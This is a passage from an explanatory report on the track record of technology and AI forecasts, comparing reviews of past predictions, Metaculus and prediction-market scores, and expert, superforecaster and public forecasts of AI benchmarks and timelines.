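Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from the study it funded, and thinks the reviews by Albright, by Fye and colleagues, and by Kott and Perconti have many of the same limitations. It found that past forecasters rarely said how confident they were, that their wording was often too vague to grade, and that most forecasts had no simple baseline forecast to compare them with. The evidence for quantitative methods still has some value because it recurs in all three of these studies. But they share a team and a grading rule, and nobody assigned methods to questions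 at random, so people may have used trend lines mainly for things that are easy to predict.

### Military forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, report a much higher hit rate. They searched for forecasts published between 1990 and 2000 about military technology in 2020. They drew 81 statements from five sources, including a magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. A few of the forecasts were for 2025.

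Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with at least four grading each statement. A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had demonstrated a complete working system in tests, put it on sale, or used it in the field, even experimentally. When graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view, giving extra weight to the graders who knew the subject best.

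The average grade was 0.76. Grades were higher for technologies that handle information than for those with physical effects.

| Kind of technology | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in sight | 0.50 |

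The 38 statements about information had an average grade of 0.87, and the 43 about physical effects had an average of 0.65. A gap this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.004, or 0.035 if a grade of exactly one half counts as a failure). Some of the statements about physical effects directly contradicted each other. Two sources expected combat aircraft to carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft, while a third expected no laser weapons on ground or air platforms.

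Kott and Perconti conclude that long-term technology forecasts can be quite accurate, and they repeated this for a NATO audience in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025). Their grading rule is lenient because a technology that appeared in 2001 counts in full towards a forecast for 2020, so the grades show little about whether the forecasters got the timing right. The graders also ignored how widely people used the technology. But Kott and Perconti made the grading harsher in one respect by rewriting "X may be possible if research goes well" as "X will be available".

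A more serious limitation, in their view, is that they didn't count technologies that appeared but that nobody had predicted, so a forecaster could score 100% by making three safe predictions and missing everything important.

The table below sets the main reviews side by side.

| Review | Forecasts | What counts as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 from one book, 33 years ahead | A panel judges it good and timely | Under 50% |
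| Fye and colleagues | 310 from many sources | The event comes within 30% of the lead time | 38–39% up to 10 years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 from 16 documents, 10 or more years ahead | The event comes within 30% of the lead time | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 from five sources, 20–30 years ahead | A working system exists anywhere by 2020 | 76% (average grade) |

The 2018 data give a rough idea of how much the scoring rule matters. Of the 423 forecasts in the statistical tests, 36% succeeded if the event had to happen on time and 56% if it only had to happen at some point. The looser rule covers about half the gap between 36% and the military sample's 76%. The rest may come from the choice of forecasts, the graders' generosity, or the military sample's larger share of information technology forecasts.

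### Dated predictions of human-level AI

None of these reviews covers predictions of human-level AI. According to AI Impacts, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group focused on risks from advanced AI, commissioned a collection of such predictions. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 of them in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Human-level AI had not arrived, so they could not report a hit rate for it and looked for patterns in the predicted dates instead. They found that the experts contradicted one another considerably, and that the experts' dates resembled those of past predictions that had already failed.

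Grace's correction overturned the paper's comparison of experts with non-experts. Sotala explained that the false conclusion came from a misunderstanding about what his codes for the data meant. Grace found the error because Sotala and his co-author had published their data.

Their other well-known finding is that experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away. People often cite this to suggest that human-level AI is always 20 years away and that the dates mean nothing. Grace's correction doesn't affect this finding, but the way the dataset counts people might. In the 1970s Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked computer scientists when human-level AI would arrive. His survey covered about ten times as many people as the other known public predictions from before 1980, and most respondents did not expect it by 2014. The dataset appears to count the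 whole survey as one prediction. If it counted each respondent, the early predictions would look much less optimistic. The pattern may therefore describe people who volunteer dates in public better than it describes researchers in general.

Even if the clustering is real, it doesn't show that the forecasters were unreasonable. Suppose someone thinks that AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. Their median arrival date is always 20 years away, because 0.966 to the 20th power is about 0.5. If they had held this view since 1960, they would have put the chance of reaching 2020 without human-level AI at one in eight, which is unlikely but not absurd. Refusing to change the 3.4% whatever happened in AI research would count against them, though.

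AI Impacts guesses that predictions about AI are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative. The 95 dates can't settle this because most are single years without probabilities, which can't show whether the forecasters were calibrated.

### Which way the errors ran

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the time an event would take about as often as they underestimated it, and Mullins reports the same for longer lead times. These findings don't support moving every AI timeline back a few years, as a reader could do if technology forecasts usually came true late.

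However, the longer-range result covers only events that had happened. Of the 423 forecasts, 187 had no date of occurrence and were left out of the calculation. The same problem made Metaculus' AI forecasters look too cautious when a grader counted only the resolved questions. Only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts had come true, and those events arrived on average six years earlier than predicted, which makes the experts look pessimistic. But many of the other 39 forecasts were presumably too optimistic. The sample also included no forecasts that something would *not* happen before a given date, so it can't show how sceptics would have done.

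Kahn and Wiener's list leaned towards optimism, since most of what they thought very likely by 2000 did not arrive on time. Forecasts of energy costs leaned towards pessimism. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues tested two ways of forecasting costs for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. One was to ask experts for a range of likely costs. The other was to extend past trends with a statistical model, using only data from before the forecast date.

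The models' ranges contained the actual cost more often than the experts' did, but both methods underestimated progress in almost all cases. Meng and colleagues think that government policies, together with social and market forces, had changed the whole energy sector in ways that past data didn't reflect. Their study is better suited to comparing methods than the reviews above, because the experts and the models forecast the same quantities and gave checkable ranges. Its weakness is that it covers only six technologies in one sector, all scored in the same year, so a single unexpected change may have affected all the results.

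### What carries over to AI

Forecasts about computing were more accurate than forecasts about other fields in both the 1960s and the 1990s, under different grading rules. The same is probably true of forecasts of AI's inputs and test results, such as the price of computation or the task time horizon, where forecasters have a measured trend to extend. The energy study suggests starting with the trend and using a wider range than experts tend to give.

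The advantage less clearly extends to forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. A forecaster can extend the trend in task time horizons, but must also decide what horizon counts as human-level AI, and past forecasts of chips and sensors can't be used to choose it. Some definitions also depend on the economy, and economic forecasts had the lowest hit rate of any subject in the 2018 study, at 18%, compared with 37% for technology. A forecast of when AI *could* do most jobs resembles the military forecasts, which required only a working system, but when AI actually does those jobs also depends on employers, laws and prices.

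The reviews offer no standard correction for optimism or pessimism. Correcting for the errors in Kahn and Wiener's list would move an AI timeline later, while correcting for those in solar panel forecasts would move it earlier. The energy case may be the closer match because AI is attracting heavy investment, and spending and policy can speed up trends in energy too. But a sceptic can reply that solar panels only had to become cheaper, whereas AI also has to do things that no machine has done before.

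## Scored AI questions on Metaculus and prediction markets

Unlike most of the forecasts in those reviews, forecasts on Metaculus and similar platforms come with probabilities and answer questions that already have resolution rules. The platforms have also hosted thousands of questions about AI, so their records show how well forecasters predict AI in particular, though mostly over months or a few years.

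### How a platform produces a record

People on Metaculus can make and change forecasts until a question closes. The platform combines these into a Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. A second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, gives more weight to people with good records, then moves the result towards 0% or 100%. Metaculus does this to offset systematic biases in people's judgment.

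Once the outcome is clear, the platform resolves the question and scores the forecasts. The score depends a lot on whether it uses the final forecast or an average over time. Suppose the community forecast is 50% for 60 days and 90% for the last 30, and the event happens. The final forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01, but the average over all 90 days is 0.17. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (Grilo, 2023) used the average over time and reported 0.126 for yes/no questions across the whole site. Metaculus's track-record page, which by default scores the forecast at resolution, showed 0.092.

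A prediction market combines forecasts through its price rather than a formula. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket risk real money, while Manifold uses a play currency called mana. A committee decides outcomes at Kalshi, according to *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026). Polymarket accepts a proposed answer unless someone challenges it within two hours. A challenge starts a dispute process.

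### Were the yes/no forecasts near chance?

Dillon's 2021 review found Metaculus forecasters badly overconfident on numeric AI questions. But Hobbhahn judged the community's accuracy and calibration "decent to good" in *How good were our AI timeline predictions so far?*, an essay for a Metaculus contest. He looked at 22 questions that closed in January 2021 and resolved between June and December. A few answers fell far outside the forecasts, including one on the price of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. Forecasters had moved towards slower progress before the questions closed, and their closing forecasts showed no clear bias towards faster or slower progress.

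Hobbhahn warned against reading much into 22 questions. He checked calibration by counting how many answers fell in each quarter of the forecast distribution, which should be five or six if the forecasts are good. Only gross overconfidence would show up in numbers that small. Still, one of his three statistical tests suggested poor calibration, though he thought its assumptions were less plausible than those of the other Bayesian test.

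In March 2023 Grilo examined Metaculus's yes/no questions and found that the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 in the "artificial intelligence" category. He called this close to random, since a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. About 36.5% of the questions in that category had resolved yes, and someone who knew this in advance and forecast 36.5% every time would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the community. But the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.168 in the same category, so the individual forecasts contained useful information that was lost in their median.

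A month later, the same author corrected two weaknesses in this critique. *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors* (Grilo, 2023) covered every AI category instead of one and added a baseline that didn't depend on hindsight. For each question, the baseline forecast was (1 + past yeses) / (2 + past questions), counting resolved questions in the same categories. The baseline scored 0.248, and the community scored 0.210.

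At the end of May, Metaculus (2023) replied with its own analysis of 64 yes/no questions, on which 2,052 people had made 10,497 forecasts. It put the community's score at 0.207.

| Yes/no questions | Number | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI category (Grilo, March 2023) | about 46 | 0.237 | 0.168 |
| All AI categories (Grilo, April 2023) | 64 | 0.210 | 0.160 |
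| All AI categories (Metaculus, May 2023) | 64 | 0.207 | 0.182 |
| Whole site (Grilo, April 2023) | 1,735 | 0.127 | 0.122 |

Metaculus objected that the March figure came from a small subset of its AI questions. That is an exaggeration, since in April Grilo counted 46 of the 64 questions in that subset. The other 18 must have averaged about 0.15 to lower the overall score as much as they did.

Metaculus also simulated what would happen if the community's probabilities were exactly right. Nearly a quarter of the simulated records scored worse than the actual 0.207, so the real record is consistent with good calibration. But this doesn't fully answer the critique, because a well-calibrated forecaster can still score poorly. Omar, in the ten-question example, was perfectly calibrated but scored 0.240 because he gave every question 60%.

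The community's forecasts were only a little better than chance. They scored 17% better than a constant forecast of 50%, compared with 49% better across the whole site. Grilo points out that someone would score 0.210 by giving 54% to everything that happened and 46% to everything that didn't, and he doubts that moving from 50% to 54% would change many decisions. Metaculus suspects that AI questions are harder than most, which may be true but would be a reason to trust AI forecasts less.

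### Why numeric questions did better

Metaculus also scored 88 numeric questions, with 13,683 forecasts from 1,114 people. It rescaled each question's range to run from 0 to 1 so that the CRPS would be roughly comparable with a Brier score. The community scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the whole range.

Much of the difference between 0.096 and 0.207 comes from the type of question. Lena's earlier forecast of a benchmark score was spread evenly from 60 to 80, and the answer was 70. Her CRPS was 1.7 on a 100-point scale, or 0.017 on Metaculus's. If the question had been whether the score would reach 70, she would have said 50% and earned 0.25, even though she knew just as much. On the numeric question she also gets credit for knowing that the score would pass 50 and stay below 90, while the yes/no question is only about the threshold she is least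 sure of.

Comparing each score with its own baseline removes some of this effect. The community improved on the even spread by 44%, which still looks much better than 17%. But the even spread is a very weak baseline, which anyone could probably beat by looking up the current value and staying near it. Metaculus didn't report results for the no-change forecast or trend extrapolation.

The Metaculus Prediction did much better than the plain median on yes/no questions but slightly worse on numeric ones, where it scored 0.103. Metaculus staff explained that the community had been overconfident on the questions it got most wrong, and that making the forecasts more extreme made this worse.

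The questions Metaculus counted as being about AI include some on funding, export bans, company strategy and the popularity of research fields. Forecasters need to understand these things to predict when AGI will arrive, but Metaculus accepts that a good record on them doesn't guarantee a good forecast of any particular event.

### The AI Progress Tournament

In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) tested whether forecasters expected too much progress or too little, which a Brier score can't show. Open Philanthropy commissioned the tournament's 111 questions in 2019, and forecasters competed for prize money. By June 2023, 69 had resolved clearly.

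Prieto took the Metaculus Prediction as each question closed and found the percentile at which the true answer fell, flipping the scale where a lower number meant faster progress. If the forecasts were well calibrated and had no directional bias, the answers should be spread evenly across the percentiles. He found no evidence of an uneven spread across all 69 questions. But when he split the questions into four categories, he found errors in opposite directions that had cancelled out.

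| Category | Example | What forecasters expected |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | The best score on a test of AI ability | Too little progress |
| Computing power | The best GPU's performance per dollar | Too much progress |
| Publications | The number of new papers in a subfield | Too much growth |
| Economic indicators | The market value of technology companies | Slightly too much growth, possibly by chance |

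The gap between benchmarks and each of the other categories was statistically significant in Prieto's main test (p < 0.01). In a second test, benchmarks and economic indicators overlapped slightly. The evidence is somewhat weaker than these tests suggest, because the questions within a category are related. For example, a single chip shortage can make several forecasts of GPU prices wrong.

These results fit the view that AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects on the wider world lag behind, which Prieto suggests but has doubts about. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the top machines had no GPUs. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. He also notes that most of the questions came due before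 or very soon after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and that nobody had thoroughly checked his analysis.

The misses were often large. When a forecast was too optimistic, the answer fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, only one in five of those answers would have fallen below the 10th.

Prieto concluded that Metaculus narrowly beat chance. He used a logarithmic score on which a forecast spread evenly over the possible answers earns zero. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all numeric questions on the site, and about 30% of them scored below zero. Prize money evidently didn't raise the tournament scores to the site-wide average, and neither did having more forecasters, at least within the range of 25 to 100 per question. The comparison with the rest of the site is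 a little unfair, because many tournament questions closed more than a year before anyone could know the answer.

Top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety specialists did better on an earlier, smaller series of questions, which they answered in late 2019 and early 2020. Of those questions, 34 had resolved. The forecasters' average score on the 11 numeric questions was 1.766, with no sign of overall bias in either direction. Prieto thought there were too few questions to check for bias by category, so opposing biases could have cancelled out unnoticed here too.

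All these analyses draw on overlapping sets of questions, so they don't amount to independent confirmations of one another.

### Metaculus questions from 2025 and 2026

The tournament results suggest that a reader should raise the crowd's forecasts of benchmark scores, but doing so in 2025 would probably have made at least one prominent forecast less accurate.

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects. OpenAI's o1 scored about 9% on it in early 2025. Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025) asked for the highest score before 2026. When 14 people had answered, their median was 64.6%, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 50.6% to 75.1%. With 24 forecasters, the Metaculus estimate was 55.4%. A Manifold market on the same benchmark, *Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025?*, had an expected value of 53.8%.

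On February 2, 2026, a month after the deadline, the top score on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard was 38.3%, according to Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026). Scores had risen more than fourfold but were still well below all three estimates. The Manifold traders were less surprised than their expected value suggests, since they had given a 38% chance to a score between 25% and 50%. The dashboard may not have been used to resolve either question, and a different leaderboard or different rules on tools could give a higher figure. The research group Epoch AI found in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that survey forecasters also overestimated 2025 scores on a coding benchmark.

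Another benchmark question on Metaculus, *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, drew 293 forecasters and resolved no. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. One forecaster noted a recent result of 49%. Another thought that about 10% of the problems contained errors, which would have put the 85% threshold close to the highest achievable score. A question on whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release also resolved no.

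We can't judge much from either outcome without the probabilities that people gave beforehand. About 70% of the questions on Metaculus's main feed resolve no, so a forecaster could do reasonably well by giving every question a low probability. Some questions are never scored. For example, Metaculus annulled the question on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in a group about the best benchmark scores before September 2026.

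Nobody appears to have published an overall Brier score or CRPS for the Metaculus AI questions that resolved in 2025 and 2026. In the two records above, forecasts tended to overestimate progress on benchmarks, but these records are far too small to overturn the tournament result, and the tournament is too old to be a reliable guide to current models.

The Metaculus questions that most resemble an AI timeline are still open. At one point in 2026, the median date on Metaculus was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first general AI. The middle half of the distribution for the second question ran from March 2028 to October 2036. Each question had at least 1,800 forecasters, compared with 25 to 100 for the tournament questions, but the larger number doesn't make up for the lack of a track record on questions of this kind.

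### Prediction markets

Manifold has the largest collection of scored AI questions. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* compares its prices with a baseline that always predicts the share of a topic's markets that resolved yes. The last three columns below give the skill scores at different times.

| Manifold topic | Markets | Resolved yes | 3 days after opening | Midpoint | 3 days before resolution |
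|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US politics | 6,146 | 36% | 25% | 38% | 67% |
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 34% | 23% | 40% | 68% |
| AI | 4,215 | 32% | 17% | 31% | 64% |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 37% | 16% | 30% | 63% |
| AI safety | 464 | 24% | 11% | 28% | 66% |
| Competition mathematics | 359 | 44% | 9% | 19% | 41% |

These figures imply a Brier score for the timeline markets of about 0.20 shortly after opening and 0.09 just before resolution. Early prices therefore contained some information beyond the base rate, but not much.

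Early prices across all of Manifold were also about eight points too high on average. Subtracting eight points from every AI market would be rash, because 6,082 of the markets concerned New Year's resolutions, which people mostly failed to keep.

These figures are provisional. The author left out markets that lasted less than a week or attracted fewer than three traders, and a reader pointed out that nobody can know either fact when a market opens. The first rule could also make prices look too high, because it removes a market that resolves yes when the event happens after four days but keeps one that resolves no at its deadline months later. The author accepted the criticism and said the post would come down.

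The evidence on Polymarket and Kalshi is thinner. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) reports Brier scores of 0.103 for Polymarket and 0.192 for Kalshi on "Science, Tech, Health" markets, measured halfway through each market's life. The category covers much more than AI, and the scores rest on roughly 28 markets for Polymarket and 37 for Kalshi. They weren't the same markets, so the gap doesn't show that Polymarket's traders are better. Hypermind, which published the report, competes with both platforms, although the scores come from the independent site Brier.fyi.

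Wasabipesto, the pseudonymous founder of Brier.fyi, built it to compare platforms on matching questions. After linking 931 markets, wasabipesto reported in *Calibration City* that no platform was best on every topic and that Metaculus did best on science. One donor had asked for a separate record of forecasts about AI capabilities and AI companies. Academic work hasn't provided one either. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a large study of calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket, groups Polymarket's technology launches with celebrity events and meme markets under "Other". No AI-only score appears to exist for either platform.

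Many AI markets are about which company is ahead. One Kalshi market pays out on the company whose model tops the coding ranking of the benchmark LiveBench at 10 a.m. Eastern time on December 31, 2026. In late August traders priced Anthropic at nearly 60 cents on the dollar, while a panel of eight experts gave it a median of 35% and OpenAI 36.7%, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). The panel also saw a 9.5% chance that a company without a contract would win, in which case all nine contracts would pay nothing. The result will help show whether the traders or the panel better understood the competition between companies, but it will be little evidence of whether either group expects AI to improve too quickly or too slowly, since the same company could win in a fast year or a slow one.

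## Experts, superforecasters and the public compared on AI progress

Metaculus and the prediction markets pool forecasts from anyone who takes part, so their records can't show whether AI knowledge or forecasting skill helps more. Since 2021, several projects have asked separately recruited groups the same questions about AI. Most of these groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. Experts were more accurate than superforecasters in the earlier projects, but the two groups are hard to tell apart in the most recent one.

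### Steinhardt's benchmark contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best AI score on each of four benchmarks on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems that Steinhardt's group had published. The other two tested whether AI could recognise actions in video and label deliberately distorted images.

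| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Distorted images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025. The results on both MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals.

The size of the MATH error was partly luck. Google released Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on the day of the deadline. The previous best was about 7%, so if Minerva had come out a day later, the forecasters would have overestimated progress. But they would then have underestimated it the following year, because their forecast for June 2023 was only 21%.

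Steinhardt thought the MATH forecasts were aggressive when he first saw them. He suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have predicted even less progress, but he couldn't show this because he knew their opinions only from conversation. So in July 2022 he published his own forecasts for June 2023, and he scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023).

Steinhardt, the expert, did well this time. The top MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and GPT-4's MMLU score was at the 66th. The Metaculus community did slightly better than he did. The MATH result fell within the range Hypermind's forecasters thought likely, but the MMLU score was far above their range for the second year running. They had forecast a month later than Steinhardt and could have read his predictions first.

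Hypermind's MMLU error was avoidable. In July 2022 its median forecast for a year later was 72.5%. Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining the methods of two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would give about 74.2%, so researchers could probably have beaten the forecast straight away. For MATH, he had listed possible sources of improvement and guessed how much each would add. Most of them came about, though he forgot that developers would train the next models on more data as well as make them bigger. His reasoning is better evidence that he understood the subject than two good percentiles.

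Steinhardt's ranking, based on two benchmarks, put Metaculus and himself roughly level at the top, followed by the AI experts and then the superforecasters from a separate 2022 tournament, with Hypermind last. The tournament had no questions about 2023, so he judged its forecasts for 2024 by how plausible they were according to Metaculus a year later. The actual results have since confirmed that the AI experts did better than the superforecasters.

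### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It offered rewards for accurate forecasts and for persuasive arguments about threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

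Four of the resolved questions were about AI capabilities. Three covered performance on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, the last of which tests reading comprehension on long texts. The fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
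|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but they were still badly surprised. If the Olympiad forecasts are treated as yes/no forecasts, the experts' Brier score is 0.84 and the superforecasters' is 0.95, both far worse than a constant 50% forecast would have scored. The gap is clearer in the logarithmic scores, which are −2.45 for the experts and −3.77 for the superforecasters.

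All four questions also depended on how quickly language models would learn to reason, so anyone who underestimated that would probably have missed on every one. They therefore provide less evidence than four independent questions would. The results show that the experts better anticipated one important development, not that experts are generally better at forecasting technology.

Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group in the tournament outperformed the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that was not statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

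The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on other subjects, including climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million.

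The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Someone who saw only the climate results would conclude that superforecasters are better at forecasting new technology.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey about AI. The panel has 339 experts, including highly cited AI researchers, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The second survey drew 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

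The experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they didn't, the experts tended to expect slightly more progress. The public expected clearly less progress. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, the median expert predicted a top score of 75% by 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 50%.

Some of the panel's forecasts can already be compared with events. Much of the later data comes from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd is a LEAP panellist who argued in early 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

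| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Top FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Top score on LiveCodeBench Pro (hard problems) in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Longest 80% task time horizon by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
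| Share of work that AI assists at the end of 2025 | About 4% in most forecasts | 5.7% |

All five forecasts look too low or likely to end up that way. But four of the five deadlines hadn't passed when Todd wrote in October 2026, and early grading favours people who expected fast progress. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion may be far too high, but nobody can say so before the end of the year.

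The median expert's FrontierMath forecast was still too low. Epoch AI reports that the top score was 40.7% at the end of 2025, and nine months later it was well above the median expert's forecast for 2030. A minority of the experts did expect such rapid progress, with 23% giving a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030. Across the panel's questions, disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. The differences between individual experts are therefore much larger than the small gap between the average expert and the average superforecaster.

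The miss on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, is less dramatic than the percentages suggest. The panel made its forecasts between November 20 and December 20, 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards, the level the median expert had expected at the end of 2030. But a reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 hard problems. Each of the leading models had solved one when the panel forecast, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so they were off by three. The earlier models had also solved three different problems between them, which suggests that the frontier had moved less than the individual scores imply. Even so, Todd puts the top score at 53% by the end of 2025, or eight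 of the 15 problems.

The forecast about work was too low for a different reason. The organisers had told the panel, based on an early version of an economics paper, that generative AI was assisting about 2% of US work hours. The panel's forecast of 4% for the end of 2025 therefore implied that the share would double. A later version of the paper gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the later figures are comparable, the share rose from 4.1% to 5.7%, or by about 40%, so the panel overestimated growth even though its forecast of the level was too low.

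### The task time horizon

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, LEAP panellists forecast the longest 80% task time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The starting value was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months. METR had found the same pace for the 50% horizon between 2019 and 2025, so the median expert's forecast was very close to an extension of the old trend.

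The starting value was out of date before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that on May 8 METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months from there, it would pass six hours in early December. In October, Todd thought his forecast of six hours by the end of the year was on track.

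The panel also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The experts' date is hard to reconcile with their shorter-range forecast. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 is about 1.2 doublings, so the doubling time would have to lengthen from seven months to more than two years. Medians from two questions may not describe any one person's view, but the experts as a group seem to have expected the trend to continue for eight months and then slow sharply. The superforecasters' medians imply a milder slowdown.

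These numbers don't fit Todd's view that superforecasters, along with the public, underestimated AI the most. Superforecasters matched the experts on the year-end horizon and expected faster progress than the experts did on the eight-hour question. Todd's ranking fits the 2022 tournament better than it fits LEAP's most recent survey.

Superforecasters may have changed their minds more. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that after four months of discussion during the tournament, neither side had materially changed the other's views on threats to humanity. Events seem to have had more effect. LEAP asked in 2025, and again nine months later, how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Among people who answered both times, the average rose by 0.39 levels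 for superforecasters, 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public. The superforecasters had started lower and nearly caught up.

### Millennium Prize Problems

The panel's forecasts about mathematics show that a reasonable-looking answer can still be far off on timing. In the 2025 survey, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Mathematicians had solved one of these seven famous problems. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter below 30%.

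Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, a 60% forecast will get a respectable Brier score of 0.16. But someone who said 60% by 2040 and assumed a constant annual chance would have given the first year only about 6%. Todd himself had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. Grading the question this early overstates how wrong the panel was about AI in general, but few people had expected a solution so soon.

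### Biology tests and laboratory work

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* examined whether AI might help someone cause an epidemic. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to predict when AI would reach several capabilities. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting virology experiments.

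Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. Within months of the survey, the institute and the nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already could. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% in 2028, but at 1.5% if AI could match the virologists. On their own assumptions, getting the date wrong had led them to underestimate the risk fivefold.

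A later study found the opposite. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. It randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from mid-2025. Before the results came in, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices in each group would complete all three core tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compared the median predictions with the actual results.

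| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
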